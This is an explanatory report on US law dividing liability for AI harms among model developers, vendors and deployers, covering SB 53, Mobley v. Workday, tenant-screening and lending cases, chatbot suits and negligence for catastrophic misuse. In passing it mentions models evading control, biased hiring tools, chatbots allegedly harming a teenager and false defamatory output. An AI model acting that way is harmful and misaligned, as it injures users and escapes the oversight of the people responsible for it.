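# Developer and deployer liability for AI harms

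## Who is the developer, who is the deployer, and what is there to divide?

Liability law for AI harms determines who pays when an AI system injures someone, costs them money or damages their property. Several firms are usually involved in one system. One company trains a general-purpose model, another builds a product on it, and a third buys and uses the product. The person harmed may never have dealt with any of them. Courts and legislatures have to decide how much of the loss each firm bears.

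Rules on hiring, lending and housing mostly bind the business that uses the system, while proposals on catastrophic risk bind the company that trained the model. The terms "developer" and "deployer" appear in both, but they refer to different companies in each.

### Two meanings of "developer"

This section distinguishes four parties. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose AI model. The system developer, or vendor, builds and sells a product for a particular use, often on another company's model. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the system in its own activity, such as an employer screening applicants. The person affected usually had no say in how the system was built or used.

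In hiring law, "developer" usually means the vendor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters from 1 January 2027, applies the word to firms that make or sell the decision tool or a component meant for one. In catastrophic-risk law, it means the company that trained the model. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, also uses the term "frontier developers".

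Much apparent disagreement about developer liability comes from this double use. Under Colorado's statute, a developer may be liable for discrimination. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A legislator could vote for both without contradiction, since Colorado's developer sells a screening tool and the Illinois developer trains a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, does conflict with the Illinois bill. It concerns the same companies but would make them pay for catastrophes however careful they had been.

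"Deploy" also has different meanings. Under SB 53, a model developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties, while Colorado's deployer is the employer or lender that runs the tool on applicants. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model and "user" for the business at the end of the chain. They complain in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses different terms. Its "provider" is, roughly, whoever develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name, and its "deployer" is their "user".

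### What each party knows and controls

No firm sees the whole chain. Model developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models, as Reed and colleagues describe, but not how buyers will use them. The firms in the middle customise the models for the settings where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically capable. The business at the end understands its own use best but may not know about defects that a firm upstream has already found. According to Reed and colleagues, this knowledge isn't passed on because firms keep it confidential, because they never noticed the risk, or because the risk arises only when different firms' components are combined. A disclosure duty could help with confidentiality but does little about risks that nobody has noticed yet.

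How much a model developer can foresee depends on the kind of system. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast a tool made for one task, such as a hiring model, with a general-purpose model. The maker of the hiring model often builds it together with the customer, so both can foresee what might go wrong. The trainer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Foreseeability limits legal liability in most settings; for example, nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone.

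Wang and colleagues nonetheless reject an exemption for model developers, because developers keep access to the core components and can control what they release. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, safeguards inside the model are more reliable than separate safeguards at every downstream firm at stopping it from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. So the party that knows most about how the model is used is often not the one with the most control over it, and an argument for making either party pay can usually cite that party's knowledge or control and ignore the other's.

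AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, make harm harder for everyone to foresee. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a model developer cannot predict which false output a novel input will produce, and a user cannot predict the sequence of steps an agent will choose. One reply is that people can foresee the general type of accident, even if not its details. *Acting with AI* accepts that this may be enough to establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not help a court divide the fault.

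### Two cases

Two invented cases show how different the harms can be. In Case A, an employer screens job applicants with a tool that a vendor built on a general-purpose model, and older applicants lose $1 million in wages. This is a routine harm, meaning a loss to identifiable people from ordinary use.

In Case B, a small firm sells a product that runs on the same model. One of the firm's customers uses the model to attack infrastructure and causes $2 billion in damage. This is a catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or damage of roughly a billion dollars or more, from one event or a series of events.

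California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill sets it at no fewer than 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months, and also counts significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The $2 billion in damage in Case B exceeds all three dollar thresholds. But SB 53 also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If the customer in Case B directed the attack throughout, the attack might not meet SB 53's definition.

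Knowledge and control are also split among the parties. In Case A, the vendor knew what the tool was for, the employer could compare the ages of the people it rejected and hired, and the model developer may never have heard of either company. In Case B, the customer, who occupies the deployer's place in the chain, did the damage on purpose. The small firm dealt with the customer, but it did not train the model and may be unable to change it.

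### How the rules divide a loss

Suppose an AI product injures someone and the loss comes to $100,000. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so if the firm was careful, the victim bears the whole $100,000. An American claimant generally has to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough legal connection between the breach and the injury, and damage (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). Under strict liability, the party responsible for the danger owes the money regardless of fault (*Strict Liability*, Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law).

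Product liability requires those who make or sell a defective product to pay for the injury it causes. The vendor owes the $100,000 if the defect caused the injury, and nothing under product liability if the product wasn't defective. Wang and colleagues note that every seller in the chain of commerce can be liable, and the court leaves them to sort out who ultimately pays. Lawyers can still argue about whether an AI model is a "product", so the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion model bill, would declare that frontier models are products.

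Suppose two firms are liable for a $100,000 loss, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the vendor and 70% on the deployer. Under proportionate liability, the vendor owes $30,000 and the deployer $70,000, and if the deployer is bankrupt, the victim goes without the $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from either firm, so the vendor carries the risk of the deployer's bankruptcy. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%, and the victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Many American states have softened this rule, most commonly by applying it only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

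A vendor that has paid the full $100,000 can seek contribution from the deployer. If the law divides by fault, as Ontario's Negligence Act does according to the Law Commission of Ontario, the vendor recovers $70,000. Some American law divides equally instead. H2O's casebook note *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* treats a "pro rata" share as an equal one, so the vendor would recover only $50,000. Jurisdictions also use "joint" and "several" in contradictory senses, according to the same note.

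Indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to bear another's liability. If the deployer promised to indemnify the vendor for this kind of claim, and the promise is enforceable, the vendor recovers all $100,000 from the deployer and pays nothing for its 30% of the fault.

People disagree about how far contracts can be trusted to divide liability between developers and deployers. Nguyen and colleagues treat the split between a model's developer and its corporate deployer as mostly a contract question, since both are well placed to negotiate, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute asserts in its bill's findings that frontier developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto firms with limited ability to test or safeguard the model. Both could be right about different pairs of companies, and the small firm in Case B lacks Microsoft's bargaining power. As *Data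 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, such a contract allocates the loss between the firms and not to the person harmed. An indemnity is also worth no more than the assets of the firm that gave it.

The choice between these rules matters far more in Case B than in Case A. Suppose a court in Case A puts 60% of the fault on the employer and 40% on the vendor. If both can pay, the applicants get their $1 million under either rule. In Case B, suppose the attacker is 70% at fault, the small firm 20% and the model developer 10%. The attacker has no money, and the small firm can raise $5 million. Under proportionate liability, the victims get $200 million from the model developer and $5 million from the small firm, about a tenth of their loss. Under joint and several liability, they can claim the entire $2 billion from the model developer, even though it bears only a tenth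 of the fault. The percentages are made up, but any split that leaves most of the fault with parties who cannot pay will produce a similar gap between the two rules.

The AI system cannot take a share of liability, because it is not a legal person and has nothing to pay with. Jurors may still want to give it one. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans read written scenarios and divide fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person prompting it and the system. About 36% put some fault on the system. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, blame moved to the victim or the person prompting the system. The participants answered alone online, whereas real juries deliberate, so the size of the effect in court is unknown. Still,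 where the law deducts the victim's share of fault from damages, adding ten percentage points to that share reduces a $100,000 award by $10,000.

### Duties, penalties and compensation

"Liability" in debates about AI can mean a regulatory duty backed by fines, a lawsuit by the government, or a victim's claim for compensation. SB 53 mainly imposes regulatory duties. It requires model developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no one is hurt.

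In a public enforcement action, the government sues on the public's behalf, typically for penalties or an order to stop the conduct. It can sue over breaches of AI-specific duties or of older, general laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether laws written with humans in mind can deal after the fact with breaches by models and agents that a company operates.

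In AGORA's text of SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The act creates no damages claim for people injured by a model, though it leaves their existing remedies in place. If the model developer in Case B had committed one violation, the maximum penalty would be one two-thousandth of the damage, and nothing in the act directs that money to the victims. Saying that SB 53 makes model developers "liable for catastrophes" is therefore misleading without specifying the kind of liability. Colorado's new law likewise leaves enforcement of its disclosure duties to the attorney general, while rejected applicants must sue under existing discrimination law. The Future of Life Institute's bill gives anyone who suffers catastrophic harm a right to sue and also lets the state pursue separate penalties.

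Victims who want compensation therefore depend mostly on older law, and it is uncertain how well that law fits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, note that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies. They see problems with proof because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Researchers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, which makes fault harder to assign even with full access. An older applicant in Case A would have to find out whether the low score came from the model, the vendor's adaptation of it or the employer's settings, and the records that might show this belong to three companies.

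## Who is sued today when AI harms individuals?

An older applicant in Case A can sue without first sorting out those three sets of records, because American discrimination law puts its duties on the business that makes the decision. The obvious defendant is therefore the employer, or in other settings the lender or landlord. Three federal statutes cover most hiring claims. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people. All three bind employers above a minimum size, and none exempts decisions made by a computer.

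An employer that buys a hiring tool doesn't pass its legal duty not to discriminate to the seller. The Supreme Court warned in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to a corporate shell. In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, a pending suit in Michigan, the defendant is the company that was hiring, as is usual. The plaintiff alleges that an AI-powered applicant-tracking system perpetuated racial bias, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain targets even if courts also start holding vendors liable, because employers still make most of the decisions.

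### Proving discrimination from selection rates

Few applicants can prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Most suits over AI hiring tools therefore allege disparate impact, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The claimant has to show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Suppose the tool in Case A produced these (invented) results:

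| Age group | Applied | Passed the screen | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| 40 and over | 500 | 120 | 24% |

The older group's pass rate (24%) is 60% of the younger group's (40%). Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies wrote for race and sex, a ratio below 80% is evidence of adverse impact. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,500 applicants, a gap of 16 percentage points is about six standard deviations, well above the two or three that courts usually look for. If only 25 people in each group had applied, with the same pass rates, the gap would be about 1.2 standard deviations, and a judge could attribute it to chance.

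Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the screen by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory method would have served as well. The ADEA has a looser defence, that the employer relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge a discriminatory stage in a selection process under Title VII even if the overall result is balanced. An employer therefore can't defend a discriminatory automated screen at the start of the process by showing that its final selections were balanced.

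A claimant who wins on disparate impact can recover lost wages, but Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for distress only with proof of intent, so a single claim is small. Also, the employer and the vendor hold the figures in the table, and a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a recruiting software vendor whose customers include two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had been rejected for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software. He sued none of the employers. The choice makes sense given the problem of proof, since a single rejection from any one employer looks unremarkable, and Workday was what the rejections had in common.

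The first complaint failed in January 2024 because the court found that it contained too little to support any theory of why a software company should be liable for hiring decisions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After Mobley amended the complaint, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin, let the case proceed on one theory.

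All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that those words only make employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin held that Workday had raised the argument too late and that it was wrong in any case. She held that a firm can itself be liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. She gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know, so without agent liability nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

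Judge Lin also said the theory does not cover vendors whose products take no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that carries the rejections. Workday's software allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

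At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The most vivid was that Mobley was rejected at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Lin thought it plausible that a machine had made that decision. But the speed of the rejection doesn't show whether the machine was running a Workday model or a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence. By her own reasoning, a rule like that would be a lot like the spreadsheet.

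Judge Lin dismissed two other theories. Mobley had argued that Workday was an "employment agency", a category the statutes cover separately. An employment agency "procures" workers, which Judge Lin took to mean finding them, and Mobley had found the job postings himself before he reached Workday's platform. She dismissed that theory for good. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, but she allowed Mobley to seek to revive those claims if discovery turned up evidence of intent.

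On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action against Workday for applicants aged 40 and over, which could expand the case from one applicant to thousands. In a collective action under the ADEA, other people with the same complaint may opt in. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the first of two certification steps allows discovery to begin. Afterwards the defendant usually asks the court to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence closely. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the first step as a "low bar".

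Workday objected that its tools behave differently for different customers, partly because some of them learn from each employer's own workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Judge Lin found that the plaintiffs had alleged a "unified policy" covering the whole group, because Workday's AI had allegedly rated or filtered everyone in it. In July 2025 she added to the group applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product line Workday acquired in 2024, and left the differences between the algorithms for the second step.

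**The 2026 rulings.** Workday next argued that job applicants, as opposed to employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have agreed with this argument, but Judge Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to fix them. Bussing, an employment lawyer, sums up the order's practical effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

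The plaintiffs rewrote those claims, and on 22 June Judge Lin let most of them proceed. Most importantly for dividing liability, the judge rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Relying on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, Judge Lin held that an agent that carries out regulated activities for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct. An applicant can therefore sue the vendor under California law without first proving a case against an employer. This apparently applies even if the applicant and the job are both outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Judge Lin struck out a new theory, which the plaintiffs had added without permission,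 that Workday was liable because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.

If a vendor and an employer are both liable, federal law does little to divide the damages between them. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII and the Equal Pay Act could not claim contribution from a union that had allegedly shared in the discrimination. By that reasoning, a vendor that paid applicants under Title VII could not recover a share from the employers, nor could the employers recover one from the vendor, unless a contract provided for it. Colorado has its own rule for dividing liability by fault.

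No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Judge Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act question because it would not bring the litigation materially closer to an end. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action as well, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

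Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's November filings, which show how much harder the second step is. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

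That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. According to the plaintiffs' account of a Workday witness's testimony, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, which is fewer than eight offers per hundred applications. Most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, and the people who joined the suit did not get the job, so their accounts can't show whether the features did harm. Workday's other point is more damaging. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery does not contain it, and without ages nobody can fill in a table like the one above.

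### Does the agent theory depend on withdrawn guidance?

The federal government has largely stopped supporting suits like Mobley's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the three hiring statutes, filed a brief backing the agent theory in April 2024 but took down its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024 had already ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The objection to the agent theory is that it developed with the EEOC's support and cannot survive without it.

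In *Algorithm as Agent*, a *Stanford Law Review Online* essay, Chang (2026) replies that the theory never depended on the EEOC. Congress included "any agent" in Title VII without defining it. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning keeps that meaning unless the statute indicates otherwise. A court that follows *Loper Bright* and interprets the text itself should therefore apply the common law of agency. Chang adds that Judge Lin's orders on the agent question did not rely on deference to the EEOC.

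Chang seems right on that narrow point. An executive order can stop the EEOC from suing, but it cannot amend Title VII, where Congress expressly included disparate impact. Without the EEOC, private claimants lose a well-funded ally and have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

Control is the harder part of Chang's argument, because under the common law an agent acts subject to the principal's control, and an employer can't see inside Workday's model, let alone direct it. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it, and that employers keep that right because they can reconfigure or disable features, audit outputs, override individual results or end the contract. But a customer can switch off or cancel almost any software, including a spreadsheet, so those powers alone can't distinguish an agent from a supplier. Chang and Judge Lin both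 draw that distinction by whether the employer has handed over the decision.

Chang develops this into a sliding scale of "decisional weight". A vendor whose software rejects people before any human looks is an agent, while one that supplies a searchable database is not. Recommendation tools are harder to classify, and for those Chang would look at what recruiters do in practice. If they are free to overrule the software but almost never do, the vendor is still an agent. This test is sensible, but it could make a vendor's status depend on how carefully each customer's recruiters review candidates. That is close to Workday's own argument that a court could only judge agency job by job.

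The age claim is more vulnerable than the agent theory. In her March 2026 ruling, Judge Lin followed a 2017 decision of the same court that she said had not depended on deference to the EEOC. But she also found the EEOC's longstanding view that the ADEA protects applicants persuasive, as *Loper Bright* still allows. If the EEOC changed its view, that support would weaken, and the two contrary appeals court rulings would still stand. A district judge's rulings don't bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, has yet to rule on either question in this case.

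State law may make some of this moot. California's October 2025 employment regulations come close to Judge Lin's test. Under them, anyone who takes over work for an employer that employers have traditionally done themselves is the employer's agent, even if automated software does that work.

The model developer in Case A is further removed from the employer. Chang argues that a company that only publishes a model's weights, for an employer to download and run, is nobody's agent, because nobody has delegated anything to it. The position of a developer that rents its model to the vendor is less clear, but the employer delegates to the vendor, and *Mobley* does not address whether that delegation could extend to the developer.

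Some plaintiffs sue AI vendors without arguing that the vendor acted as the employer's agent. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which puts duties directly on companies that assemble reports on people for employers, lenders and landlords. The plaintiffs therefore need not prove that Eightfold made any hiring decision or that its tool was biased.

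### Tenant screening

The Fair Housing Act prohibits conduct such as refusing to rent or otherwise making a home unavailable because of race or disability, and it does not limit the ban to landlords. A vendor can be liable without being anyone's agent if its conduct made a home unavailable. Courts have disagreed about when a vendor's conduct has that effect.

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, two Black women who paid rent with housing vouchers sued SafeRent over the applicant scores it sold to landlords. They alleged that the scores relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which guarantee much of the rent, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed the fair-housing claims to proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to limits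 on scoring voucher holders for five years. The court approved the settlement in November 2024 and never ruled on whether the scores discriminated.

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* went to trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move in with her, but the landlord refused after CoreLogic's criminal-record tool reported a disqualifying record, an old shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. In July 2023, the same month as the SafeRent ruling, a federal judge in Connecticut held that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act. The landlord had chosen which categories of record the tool should flag and had decided what to do about flagged records. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit.

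The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Massachusetts judge assumed the allegations were true, while the Connecticut judge had heard evidence. The products also differed. SafeRent allegedly chose what went into its score and how much each item counted, while CoreLogic's tool applied filters the landlord had set, which makes it more like Judge Lin's spreadsheet. Workday's lawyers now describe its product much as CoreLogic described its tool, as something customers configure and control. If the evidence supports that description, the Connecticut ruling is the better guide to how *Mobley* might end.

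The judge did, however, find that CoreLogic had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act in handling Arroyo's request for her son's file. As in the Eightfold suit, this claim relied on the vendor's own legal duty, which was easier to establish than liability for the landlord's decision.

### Lending and the duty to give reasons

A rejected borrower is entitled to learn the reasons for the rejection, while a rejected job applicant usually isn't. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days, and must either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, and the lender must say what lowered the score, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt.

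The duty has no exception for models that the lender cannot interpret. A bank that buys a scoring model must be able to extract the true reasons for a decision from it, get them from the vendor, or use something else. The burden therefore falls first on the deployer, who has a strong incentive to shift it to the vendor by contract. Regulation B also defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A vendor whose software effectively approves and refuses loans might meet that definition and could then be sued directly, roughly as the phrase "any agent" allows in hiring cases.

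Telling a borrower the reasons for a lender's decision helps only a little with the problem of proof. She can dispute an item that was counted against her if it's wrong, but she still can't see how the model treated everyone else, and a disparate-impact claim requires that evidence.

Disparate-impact claims have a weaker legal basis in lending than in hiring or housing. Title VII provides for them in its text, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable provision, so claimants have relied heavily on Regulation B and its official commentary. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, proposed amending it to state that the act does not recognise disparate-impact claims, in line with Executive Order 14281. *Loper Bright* helps borrowers here because courts need not defer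 to the Bureau's new reading of the act, though they need not defer to the old one either. The proposal left in place lenders' duty to give reasons for adverse credit decisions.

States can still act against lenders under their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the attorney general alleged that the company's automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers.

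### Chatbots, where the developer is the seller

The deployer is sued first in all these cases because a business stands between the software and the person it harms. But the company that trained a consumer chatbot's model often also built the app, runs it and deals with the user, so an injured user sues the developer.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known example of a lawsuit over AI harm to an individual. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personas. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was a defective product and that the company was negligent in offering it to children. She needed to show that the app's design was unsafe and that it contributed to her son's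 death.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes, but she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of reliable age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because a chatbot's design is mostly visible in what it writes.

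The claim against Google matters more for the division of liability, because Google did not sell the app. The founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into Character.AI. Under ordinary product-liability law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. Judge Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed against Google as a component manufacturer.

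Under that rule, a model developer in Case A or Case B could be held liable if its engineers helped a customer fit the model into the product. A developer that sold general access to its model and never heard about the product would be hard to hold liable, unless the model itself were defective. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar suits in other states, on undisclosed terms. The settlement sets no precedent, and no jury in *Garcia* decided whether the app was defective or whether Google's part in it was substantial.

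OpenAI faces similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company in a California court that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits alleging psychological harm or death followed in November. OpenAI both develops the model and sells the product, so the plaintiffs do not need a component theory.

A developer can be easy to sue without being liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT produced false statements about a man in answer to a journalist's prompts, and the journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false. A Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025. Chang contrasts the case with *Mobley* because the journalist chose the prompt and judged the answer himself, so he had not handed OpenAI any decision. That reasoning fits a defamation case with a sceptical reader better than it fits *Garcia*,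 where the complaint was about the effect of the conversation itself on a child.

Like Workday's applicants, claimants in chatbot cases face a defendant that holds the records. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint in *Emma Doe v. Google*, a suit over the Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl, relies on logs from the girl's school laptop. Those logs include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them, and the complaint alleges that Google suppressed the rest of the conversation.

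## Who would pay under existing US law if an AI model caused a catastrophe?

Unlike the families in the chatbot cases, who could sue a company whose app their children had used, the victims of the infrastructure attack in Case B never dealt with anyone in the chain. The attacker, who is also the deployer, owes the whole $2 billion, since deliberately wrecking property is a tort as well as a crime. But the attacker has no money, so the victims will seek payment from the small firm that sold the product and from the model developer.

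Victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which state courts have built up case by case. They would probably start with negligence, which *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

### Negligence

A careless firm pays only if it owed the victim a duty of care. This is usually easy to show for physical harm, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that judges often follow, provides that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The victim doesn't have to be a customer. Both the model developer and the small firm helped give strangers a model that can attack infrastructure, so both would ordinarily owe the duty.

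Judges can make exceptions to the duty of care on policy grounds, and often have for businesses that sell ordinary things to people who misuse them. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have a driving licence. Courts are less willing to make exceptions for very dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about the 2001 anthrax letters, the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it.

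Case B falls in between. The developer sold access openly, as a car dealer sells cars, and most customers presumably use the model for harmless work. But few cars can do $2 billion in damage. If the attacker had stolen the model from a poorly secured server, the anthrax case would be a close match.

The duty may also cover much less than $2 billion. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it. The Supreme Court refused to compensate that company because it didn't own the ship. In Case B, the attack might destroy $600 million of equipment and cost businesses across the region $1.4 billion in sales while the power is out. The equipment's owners could sue for negligence, but most of the businesses couldn't, however careless the developer was. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses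 that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

**Careless release.** Next, the victims have to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care. A jury would consider whether the developer tested the model's ability to attack infrastructure, trained it to refuse such requests, watched for suspicious use and kept its riskiest abilities for customers it had vetted. Some companies already take such precautions. Anthropic, for example, delayed the public release of a powerful model in 2026 because it was so good at hacking. A developer that released a similar model with no precautions would have trouble justifying that decision. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge whether a developer was careless without understanding the model's inner workings, just as they judge human error without neuroscience.

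A model can help a criminal even if its developer was not careless. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for the break-in seems wrong, because the same lessons are useful to many honest people.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) predicts that courts will ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about making such systems safe. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

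If Weil is right, a developer that did what its competitors do would probably win Case B, but following industry practice wouldn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them.

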